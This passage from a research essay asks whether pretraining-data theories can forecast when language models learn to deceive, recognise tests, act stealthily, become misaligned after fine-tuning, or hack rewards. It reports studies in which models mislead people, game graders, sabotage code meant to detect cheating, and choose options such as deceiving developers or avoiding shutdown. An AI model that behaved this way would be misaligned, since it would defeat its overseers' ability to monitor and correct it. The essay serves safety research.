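Hagendorff gave ten language models 1,920 short questions, each with two possible answers. In half of them, the model had to say where a person with a false belief would look for a valuable object. In the other half, it had to keep a burglar away from the object by pointing to a room or putting a label on a box. In the harder versions, the other person has heard that a trick is coming, so the model has to tell a burglar the truth to mislead them.

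In each cell, the first figure is for rooms and the second for labels. Guessing would give about 50 percent.

| Task | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Say where a misled person will look | 99%, 83% | 99%, 98% |
| Say where a person who expects a trick will look | 86%, 94% | 95%, 99% |
| Mislead a burglar | 90%, 98% | 98%, 100% |
| Mislead a burglar who expects a trick | 6%, 3% | 12%, 62% |
| The same, with written reasoning | 3%, 4% | 70%, 73% |

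Among earlier models, GPT-2 XL misled the burglar 50 percent of the time and text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, did so 63 percent of the time. Hagendorff describes both as chance level, but random guessing would be unlikely to produce a score of 63 percent over hundreds of questions. The ability may therefore have begun to appear earlier than the paper suggests, unless the score came from a simple bias toward certain answers.

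The results for the wary burglar are better evidence about the order of learning. ChatGPT usually predicted correctly where a person who expected a trick would look, but it almost never used this prediction to choose what to do. It scored about 5 percent, whereas random mistakes would have pulled its score toward 50 percent. Hagendorff suggests that it treated the question as the simpler version, in which a plain lie works. Models made a similar mistake on NeQA, where they answered as if the "not" weren't there. An older GPT-3 model scored 48 percent on the wary burglar questions, so scores fell from near chance to far below it with ChatGPT, then partly recovered with GPT-4.

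This looks like a composite skill that models learn after its parts. But frequency could also explain the order, because double bluffs are much rarer in stories than plain lies. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to count the double bluffs and plain lies and measure how many examples of each a model needs to learn it.

We also can't tell which difference between the older and newer models caused the leap. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) lists larger size, memorization from larger datasets and newer training methods as possible causes, and only some of these would fit a theory of pretraining data. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that Hagendorff's prompts state who knows what and supply a goal that deception would achieve. The experiment therefore shows that a model can work out how to deceive when the prompt gives it a reason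 to, but not how a model might otherwise come to have such a reason.

Hagendorff's study also offers some evidence on the last two abilities in the list. GPT-4 usually misled the wary burglar in the room task when it could write out its reasoning, but seldom when it couldn't, so its unwritten planning was weak. Models also lost track of which object was where while they reasoned, which would make it hard to keep a false story consistent. But these tests date from July 2023, and current models are far more capable.

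### Recognizing a test

Two studies of test recognition across model sizes reach opposite conclusions. Both used 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues published in 2024 to measure what models know about themselves and their circumstances. Each prompt is labeled as part of a test or as ordinary use.

Both studies looked for the distinction inside the models. The researchers took the difference between a model's average internal activity on prompts about being tested and its average on prompts about ordinary use, and used it to sort the 400 prompts. They scored the sorting by AUROC, the chance that a random pair of prompts, one of each kind, is in the right order, which is 0.5 for guessing.

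Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, tested 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They report that the distance of a model's score from 0.5 grows as a power law in model size. They say this makes it possible to forecast deceptive behavior in larger models, but that claim is too strong, because the law is a curve fit with no connection to the training text, the researchers didn't test it on a model left out of the fit, and a model that recognizes a test need not behave deceptively in it. They also left out the Qwen models, whose scores didn't rise with size, partly because earlier work suggested that these models had seen benchmark questions during training.

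Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, included Qwen again and tested 11 models from three families. In six Qwen 2.5 models, the score rose from 0.71 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.79 at 3 billion, fell to 0.69 at 7 billion and was 0.73 at 32 billion. In three Gemma 2 models, it fell steadily from 0.76 to 0.59 as size increased. The highest score, 0.87, came from a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters. Two checks found no sign that the models had memorized these particular prompts.

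Manek also asked the models directly which prompts were tests. The smallest Gemma 2 model was right 77 percent of the time and the largest 51 percent. The Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters had the best internal scores in their family, but did slightly worse than chance when asked. A forecast of test recognition would therefore need to specify whether the signal must appear inside the model or in its answers.

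Some of this variation is probably noise. With 400 prompts, chance alone typically moves an accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, and both studies reported the best of many layers for each model, which inflates the scores. But noise can't explain Gemma's drop of 26 points. The results give no dependable curve to extrapolate. Manek's smallest model also scored well above 0.5 already, so the experiment didn't capture an onset.

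### Stealth and situational awareness

Google DeepMind tests its Gemini models on two sets of tasks that Phuong and colleagues introduced in 2025. The situational awareness tasks require a model to notice relevant facts about its own setup and act on them. The stealth tasks require it to pursue a goal without arousing suspicion, which also takes planning and consistency. Google DeepMind argues that a model would need basic situational awareness and the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause severe harm in the ways the company considers most important.

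According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 situational awareness tasks and 1 of 4 stealth tasks. It did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro on many tasks, although it was newer and generally more capable. Some of its written reasoning during these tests showed that it recognized that the environment was artificial. The testers looked for deliberate underperformance and found none.

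Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reported a success rate of almost 100 percent on three situational awareness tasks that no earlier model had solved consistently. Results on the other situational awareness tasks were uneven, and performance on stealth had hardly changed.

The new model was based on Gemini 3 Pro, which suggests that the two shared most of their pretraining. If so, a count of pretraining text couldn't have predicted the jump. The tests of the new model also focused on Deep Think, a mode in which it reasons for longer, so some of the improvement may come from extra computation during use. In either case, theories of pretraining data wouldn't cover the cause.

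None of these studies compares when an ability appeared with a forecast made beforehand. Google DeepMind relies on a "safety buffer" instead. It sets an alert threshold below each dangerous level of ability and assumes that if a model hasn't reached the threshold, no model developed before the next regular tests will reach the dangerous level. This is sensible if abilities improve slowly compared with the testing schedule. Going from unreliable to almost perfect on three tasks in three months is fast, although Gemini 3.1 Pro still didn't reach the alert threshold. In an April 2026 update to a 2025 announcement, Google DeepMind added a category of abilities to track, and its *Frontier Safety Framework* now lists stealth and situational awareness in that category.

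### An attempted forecast

Test recognition is a good candidate for a forecast because researchers have counted relevant text in pretraining data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used lists of terms to find text about AI, including fictional AI, in a large collection of web pages, and flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining data.

Most of that text has nothing to do with testing. Suppose that 1 percent of it describes an AI being tested, and that recognizing the test would improve prediction on 1 percent of the tokens in those passages. Then

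use frequency = 0.093 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about one token in 108,000

If the learning threshold is 1,000 examples, a model should recognize tests after about 108 million training tokens, which is about 0.02% of the 550 billion that Tice and colleagues used to train their own models.

Only the 9.3 percent was measured. If each of the other three numbers could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the forecast ranges from about 100,000 to 100 billion tokens. Even the upper end is hard to reconcile with Manek's results, because the largest Gemma 2 model was trained on far more text than that and still couldn't identify tests when asked.

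Better counting could narrow the first two guesses. Researchers could estimate the threshold by inserting invented examples into the training data, as Gu and colleagues did with biographies. But a forecaster would also need to know which other skills the model must learn first and choose a pass mark.

The frequency formula applies to skills that improve prediction of the training text, such as predicting that an AI in a story will realize it is in a laboratory. The biggest gap is that recognizing the current prompt as a test may be a different skill. A model could also learn to recognize tests from exam papers, without reading anything about AI, in which case the count of AI-related text would be the wrong input to the formula.

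Tice and colleagues have released versions of their models trained with AI-related text and versions trained with most of it removed. Running the same test-recognition prompts on both would take little effort and would show whether that text affects a model's ability to recognize tests.

### Rare skills and hard skills

The main argument for expecting a frequency theory to apply to deception is that lies, secrets and misunderstandings are common in human writing. Hagendorff similarly explains the results on the burglar tasks by proposing that models learn strategies from descriptions of deception in their training data once they have enough parameters. If Michaud and colleagues are right that networks learn the most frequently used skills first, models should learn the basic abilities needed for deception early.

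The trouble is that a skill can arrive late because it is rare or because it is hard. Michaud suggested in the January 2026 essay that the mechanisms most relevant to safety may be widely used but hard to learn. Here is what that could look like, with invented numbers:

| | An obscure fact | A common but difficult skill |
|---|---|---|
| How often it helps | Once in 1 billion tokens | Once in 10,000 tokens |
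| Examples needed | 1,000 | 100 million |
| Tokens before the model learns it | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Forecast if every skill needs 1,000 examples | 1 trillion | 10 million |

A frequency ranking would put the difficult skill far ahead of the fact, although the model learns them at the same time. The forecast for the difficult skill would be 100,000 times too early. Such an early forecast carries a risk, because developers who saw the predicted date pass without the skill appearing might conclude that it never would.

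Most of the abilities behind deception also seem to combine simpler ones, so extra examples might not help much until the model has learned those simpler abilities. For example, keeping a lie consistent requires remembering the lie, the truth and what each listener has heard.

Michaud's suggestion is still a hypothesis. A direct test would vary the number of passages about false beliefs in the pretraining data, hold everything else fixed, and record when the ability appears. Experiments that removed or added relevant pretraining text have measured other outcomes.

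### Removing dangerous knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested whether a model can acquire knowledge when the relevant text is removed from its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on web text, with and without documents related to dangerous biology. Their strictest filter removed about 8 percent of the pretraining documents, including many harmless ones.

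The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the removed topics when they weren't shown possible answers. Their general abilities didn't noticeably suffer. Even when they were fine-tuned for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, they resisted relearning it much better than models with safeguards added after pretraining.

This fits the most basic prediction of a frequency theory, that a model won't learn what its training text never requires. However, the filtered models could still reason about the facts they lacked. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, these models could use it about as well as the others.

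Deception depends much more on reasoning than on obscure facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge that comes from a small set of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which don't require such knowledge. The ability to model beliefs is as widespread in text as these tendencies, though it isn't one itself. Removing every passage that exercises it would remove most fiction, and a model also needs it to explain things to a confused reader.

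Some parts of situational awareness might be easier to remove. Tice and colleagues suggest filtering out detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, because these could help a model infer when someone is watching. But a model might still work out its situation from its prompt, just as the filtered models learned biology from passages in their prompts.

### Text about AI misbehavior

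Being able to deceive is different from tending to do so. When Hagendorff removed the burglar and any stated reason to lie, ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave misleading directions or labels in only 17 percent of cases. Telling GPT-4 to imagine ruthless competition raised its rate on the label task from 23 to 91 percent without changing its parameters. A model's tendency to deceive can also exceed its ability. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency to deceive strategically in some limited circumstances, though Google DeepMind judged it too poor at stealth and situational awareness for this to be likely to cause severe harm.

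Tice and colleagues tested whether the amount of text about AI misbehavior in the training data affects a model's tendency to misbehave. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their text about AI. For two of the models, they added invented documents, about 1 percent of the training tokens, in which AI systems faced a difficult choice and behaved either badly or well. They then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in thousands of scenarios, each with an acceptable option and a "misaligned" one, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.

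| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the invented documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehavior added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good behavior added | 9% | 6% |

Training a model on text about AI does affect how it answers, even in scenarios that the added documents didn't cover. But the amount of text predicts the size of the effect poorly, since the same quantity raised misaligned choices by 6 points in one case and lowered them by 36 in the other. Timing also mattered. Before post-training, adding about 500 million tokens of these documents near the end changed the models' choices more than adding about ten times as many throughout.

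These results concern the models' dispositions rather than their abilities. The models trained with and without AI-related text averaged 49 and 48 percent on seven tests of general ability, yet they differed by 14 to 18 percentage points in how often they made misaligned choices. The experiment compared finished models of one size, so it did not measure when this behavior first appeared. The researchers also trained each model only once, and choosing between two written options is very different from carrying out a deception.

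The effect of the examples of good behavior largely persisted after post-training. All four models went through the same fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model whose training data included examples of good behavior chose the misaligned option 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text.

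The effect of the bad examples reversed after post-training. The model trained on extra documents about AI misbehavior then made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for later training to target. Ranking the two finished models' misalignment by how much AI misbehavior appeared in their training data would therefore have put them in the wrong order.

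## Can theories of pretraining data predict behaviors that come from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning?

Pretraining text exists before training starts, so researchers can count in advance how often each kind of example appears in it. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own examples, as AlphaZero did by playing against itself. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. How often a behavior appears in the training data therefore depends on how often the model already does it, which changes as the model learns.

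### Frequencies that change during training

Suppose a model cheats on a coding task once in 10,000 attempts, and every time the grader rewards it for cheating, it becomes 20 percent more likely to cheat again (these numbers are invented). The first success takes 10,000 attempts on average, the second about 8,300 more and the third about 6,900. After 47 successes the model cheats half the time. If each success multiplies the rate by g, the average number of attempts this takes is roughly

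(1 / starting rate) × g / (g − 1)

With a g of 1.2, that is 6 divided by the starting rate.

| Starting rate | Chance of at least one success in 100,000 attempts | Average attempts until the model does it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 60,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 10% | 6 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | 600 million |

A training run of 100,000 attempts will usually find and reinforce the first behavior but almost never find the third. The change also looks sudden, because the rate stays below 1 percent for about 99 percent of the wait.

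Pretraining matters because it largely sets how often a model shows a behavior before fine-tuning or reinforcement learning begins. But a data theory would have to be very precise to predict that rate. The difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million is 9.2 nats over a whole response. For a 1,000-token response, that is about 0.009 nats per token, less than half the 0.02 nats by which Kaplan and colleagues' average losses varied with the random initialization alone.

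Supervised fine-tuning has produced one of the least expected behaviors on record, even though it should be easier to forecast because developers choose the examples beforehand and their frequencies stay fixed.

### Broad misbehavior from narrow examples

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The fine-tuning data contained no such answers, so a forecast based on their frequency in that data would not have predicted when they would appear.

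The rate of misaligned answers depends a lot on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Betley's group got misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time on eight questions chosen for their interesting results, but 6 percent of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the effect with 6,000 examples of bad advice in any of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. All the bad-advice datasets caused more misalignment than insecure code did. The effect also appeared when they used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for wrong answers. A reward is a single number that carries very little information about how to be malicious, so they suggest that the training draws on something the model had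 already learned.

Larger models seem more likely to become misaligned when fine-tuned, at least on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were more misaligned than their secure-code copies with both random seeds. The correlation between model size and the strength of the effect was 0.67.

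That doesn't make 200 billion parameters a general threshold. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law and security. All four became misaligned, at rates of 17 to 35 percent. The model size at which misalignment appears evidently depends on what the fine-tuning data are about, and probably on how they are written.

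### When does the misalignment begin?

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested checkpoints saved during fine-tuning, which lasted about 40 steps of 128 examples each. For every run that ended up misaligned, they found the last checkpoint that was not significantly worse than its secure-code counterpart.

| Model | Parameters | Last safe step | Share of the coding task already learned |
|---|---|---|---|
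| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 671 billion | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 671 billion | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 235 billion | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 235 billion | 12 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 28 | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 32 | 100% |

In the first DeepSeek-V3.1 run, alignment stayed close to its twin's until step 8, or about 1,000 examples, and then fell sharply. The models mostly learned to write insecure code first and became misaligned afterward, so a developer who stopped early could often keep the skill without the side effect. (A checkpoint can count as safe here because the test was too small to detect a slight decline.)

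The difference between DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and DeepSeek-V3.1 is hard to explain with a theory that uses only pretraining data. The first is the pretrained model, and the second has also been through post-training. They have the same size and the same pretraining text, yet one became misaligned after step 8 and the other after step 36. The base model also became misaligned with only one of its two seeds. The gap could be partly chance, since the two Qwen3-235B runs differ by a factor of two.

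In other measurements, the change looks more gradual. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that in most cases misalignment rose as the training loss fell, roughly tracking the logarithm of the loss. They also tested whether different learning-rate schedules could keep a model better aligned elsewhere while it learned the narrow task equally well, and found no meaningful difference. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an analysis by Arnold and Lörch in which changes in alignment accounted for only about 3 percent of the total change in behavior, and alignment declined last, after style and persona had changed.

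Wang and colleagues instead varied the share of bad examples, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared once 25 percent of the health advice (1,500 examples) was bad, but for code, it appeared only once 75 percent of the examples (4,500) were insecure. A forecaster who applied the health threshold to code would have predicted misalignment at a third of the number of insecure examples actually needed.

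### What pretraining leaves behind

The leading explanation does involve pretraining. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's internal activity on pretraining text into 2.1 million features, which people can often interpret. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", controlled misalignment most strongly. It is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment.

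They propose that a model learns many kinds of character from its pretraining text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the ones that would give bad advice, because this lowers the loss. The other traits of those characters are strengthened too. The feature also provided an early warning, becoming more active when only 5 percent of the examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero. Like Howe's previous-token heads, though, it can be used as a warning only after training has started, and only by someone who knows what to measure.

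If these characters come from pretraining text, perhaps researchers could count how much of that text there is. Vetter and colleagues came close to trying this. They found features in their four models that cause misalignment when strengthened. Strengthening one of them raised the rate of misalignment to 62 percent. They then searched a million web documents for the ones that activated those features most, and found fictional villains, stories of domination and coercion, and a lot of sarcasm.

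But fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make the models misaligned. Even when another model had rewritten the documents as questions and answers, the highest rate of misalignment was 4.6 percent, and the fine-tuned model that reached it gave incoherent answers nearly a third of the time. When a model wrote new question-and-answer pairs based on the same documents, the rate reached 10.4 percent with few incoherent answers. Pairs based on random documents produced a rate of 4.0 percent in the same setting. So both the subject matter and the form of the text affect misalignment, and counting villains would not measure the effect of form.

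Human authorship probably isn't what made the web documents ineffective. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that people had posted to a question-and-answer site, and the models became broadly misaligned, more so with the most downvoted answers than with the most upvoted ones. The important difference may be that these posts were already answers to questions, while Vetter's group had to convert blog posts and fan pages.

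Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea of an evil persona. They tested whether they could predict, before fine-tuning, which prompts would draw misaligned answers. For each of 822 prompts, they recorded the original model's internal activity and measured its distance from the average for the fine-tuning prompts. Prompts closer to that average drew more malicious answers after fine-tuning, with a mean rank correlation of -0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only -0.07.

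They also rewrote the bad advice as code and the bad code as advice, which cut misalignment by about half on average. The internal direction associated with misalignment was similar in models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice (cosine similarity of 0.77), but unrelated in models trained on bad medical advice and insecure code (-0.04). When they removed the insecure-code direction from the medical model, it became more misaligned.

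This counts against the idea that a single persona explains every case. It is compatible with a collection of features that different datasets strengthen to different degrees, which is roughly what Vetter and colleagues found.

The correlation of -0.73 is less precise than it sounds because Li and colleagues averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer of each network. Zhang and colleagues, who also used activity recorded before fine-tuning, explained 20 to 50 percent of the variation in scores between questions. Both methods predict where misbehavior will show up, but not the step at which it will start. They also need a finished pretrained model, so neither works from the pretraining text alone.

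### Reward hacking

A model hacks its reward when it gets a high score without doing what the developer wanted, for example by making a program's tests pass without fixing the program. In 2022 Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found that this can start suddenly as systems get larger. They trained systems of different sizes on slightly wrong rewards. In one simulation, a network controlled some of the cars near a highway ramp and was rewarded for high average speed. Smaller networks helped traffic merge. Larger ones learned to hold back the cars on the ramp, which kept the highway fast while the others waited. As networks got larger, the reward went up, but the outcome people cared about got abruptly worse. Pan and colleagues called such changes phase transitions and warned that trends from smaller systems might not predict them.

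In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic connected reward hacking to emergent misalignment. They told a pretrained model about ways to cheat, either in its prompts or in invented documents that it trained on, and then used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. The model's scores on tests of misalignment rose as it learned to cheat, although nobody had trained it for those tests. In 12 percent of trials on one test, it sabotaged code meant to detect cheating.

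This experiment suggests that data theories could help predict cheating, because documents describing a cheat can raise its starting rate enough for reinforcement learning to find it. In principle, someone could count such documents in ordinary pretraining text. However, in the same study, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the wider misalignment, even though the model still cheated. The data might therefore be enough to predict when cheating starts but not when misalignment does.

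Wang and colleagues found a milder effect a few months earlier. A model that learned to cheat on real coding problems became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. It scored 0 percent on their main misalignment test, but its toxic-persona feature was still more active. Vetter and colleagues report that in a later study, by Jørgenvåg and colleagues in 2026, reinforcement learning amplified emergent misalignment even though the rewards looked harmless.

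### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or amplify them?

If reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable, a theory of pretraining could still predict which abilities a finished model might have. Yue and colleagues argued for this view of reinforcement learning in 2025. They gave models many attempts at each math or coding problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but their pretrained versions overtook them when both had enough attempts.

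An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average solved with 1 attempt | Average solved with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model much better at problem A, which it could already solve, but the model no longer finds the solution to problem B that it used to find occasionally. The change looks like a new ability if the model gets one attempt at each problem, and like a loss if it gets 256.

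Replies to Yue's group looked for problems that the original model never solved. Also in 2025, Sun and colleagues trained models on families of programming problems where many attempts had all failed. The reward stayed near zero for a long time, then accuracy rose abruptly to almost perfect. They first had to reward partial progress, because a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from.

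The two results may be compatible. A model that "never solved" a problem may just have a success rate too low to measure. Even if the rate is close to zero, the model may have each necessary skill but be unable to combine them. "Adding" and "amplifying" may then describe the same process from different starting rates.

The leading labs' own figures show how much can change after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, a coauthor of the 2020 scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the numbers he used, including scores on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities:

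| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 had much more reinforcement learning than GPT-4o. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models with equal loss have equal capabilities, but this evidently stops holding once post-training differs. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower limit on what a model can do, but no upper limit.

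Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, sees methods other than pretraining as mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from learning to predict data, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The figures above don show whether he is right, because a higher score after reinforcement learning could come from new abilities or more reliable old ones. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining.

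What a pretraining theory could forecast depends on whether reinforcement learning mostly amplifies existing abilities or can also build new ones from them. If it mostly amplifies, the theory could predict a list of latent abilities, much like the hidden abilities in Park and colleagues' image models, but developers would still need a second forecast of when each one becomes reliable. If it can build new abilities, the finished model might have some that are not on the list, and missing an ability is the more dangerous kind of error for a safety forecast.

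### What would a forecast of post-training need?

The most important input is the starting rate. Developers can estimate it by sampling from the pretrained model, but a behavior that occurs once in 100 million attempts takes about 100 million samples to observe. Sampling is therefore about as slow as waiting for reinforcement learning to find the behavior. It is quicker to write out an example of the behavior and compute the model's probability for it. However, this covers only one wording, and a model could cheat on a test, for example, in thousands of ways.

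Whether a model learns to cheat also depends on how well the alternatives are rewarded. If it starts out finding an honest solution in 1 of every 100 attempts and gets full reward for it, the formula above predicts that it will settle on that solution after about 600 attempts, long before it is likely to cheat even once. If the tasks are too hard to solve honestly, training has no honest solution to reinforce instead of cheating. When reward hacking appears could therefore depend as much on how hard the tasks are as on the pretraining text.

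Prerequisites can change the forecast most of all. Suppose a behavior takes two steps, and the model gets each right once in 10,000 attempts, independently, so it completes both once in 100 million. If training rewards only the finished behavior, the model would need about 600 million attempts to reach a 50 percent success rate. If training rewards each step separately, it would need about 60,000 attempts per step, or 120,000 in total. With this kind of partial credit, which Sun and colleagues used, the same pretrained model would show the behavior 5,000 times sooner.

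No published theory combines these inputs into a date for a language model. The working alternative is curve fitting. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning experiments in 2025 and fitted the pass rate R after compute C with an S-shaped curve:

R = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R_0 is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the pass rate is halfway between them, and B sets how steep the rise is. A curve fitted to the earlier part of a run accurately predicted the pass rate at 100,000 GPU-hours. They also found that some choices of method raise the ceiling, while others only help the model reach it sooner.

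Developers can already use this method, whereas no data theory of post-training is ready to use. But like OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding, it works only for problems that the model has started to solve. The curve also doesn't predict side effects, so a model could learn to cheat during a run that improves exactly as predicted.

### Onsets that move when methods improve

A forecast of how much training compute a model needs to gain an ability can become outdated even if it was right when made, because better methods let later models reach the same ability with less compute. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, which Kaplan attributes to rapid algorithmic progress.

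Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the gains from better data and better model recipes. They took a public model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the combined gain is about 44 times. A skill that needed 10^19 operations in 2019 would then need about 2 × 10^17 with 2025 methods, if it improved as much as the average.

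The larger share, which comes from cleaner text, is easier for frequency theories to handle. Cleaner text can raise the use frequency of a skill, but researchers can recount it. Better models are harder to handle because they presumably change the learning threshold, which researchers would have to measure again for each new design.

Forecasters also can't safely measure the correction on small models. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help more as training runs get larger. In his invented example, one change makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A forecaster who applied the small-run result to the large run would overestimate the compute needed by a factor of about 3.6.

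Stating the forecast in terms of loss avoids part of this problem, because the loss already includes the effect of better methods. For example, Pachocki, quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026), expects "further transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, and adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be." Because this forecast gives a loss but doesn't name a behavior, no test could show it to be wrong.

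It is also uncertain when models will reach that loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss on a private collection of code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. Going from GPT-4o's loss of 0.90 to 0.69 would take almost ten years at the old rate and about 16 months at the new one. Mowshowitz mentions that the collection is small and that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens during that period, either of which could distort the trend.
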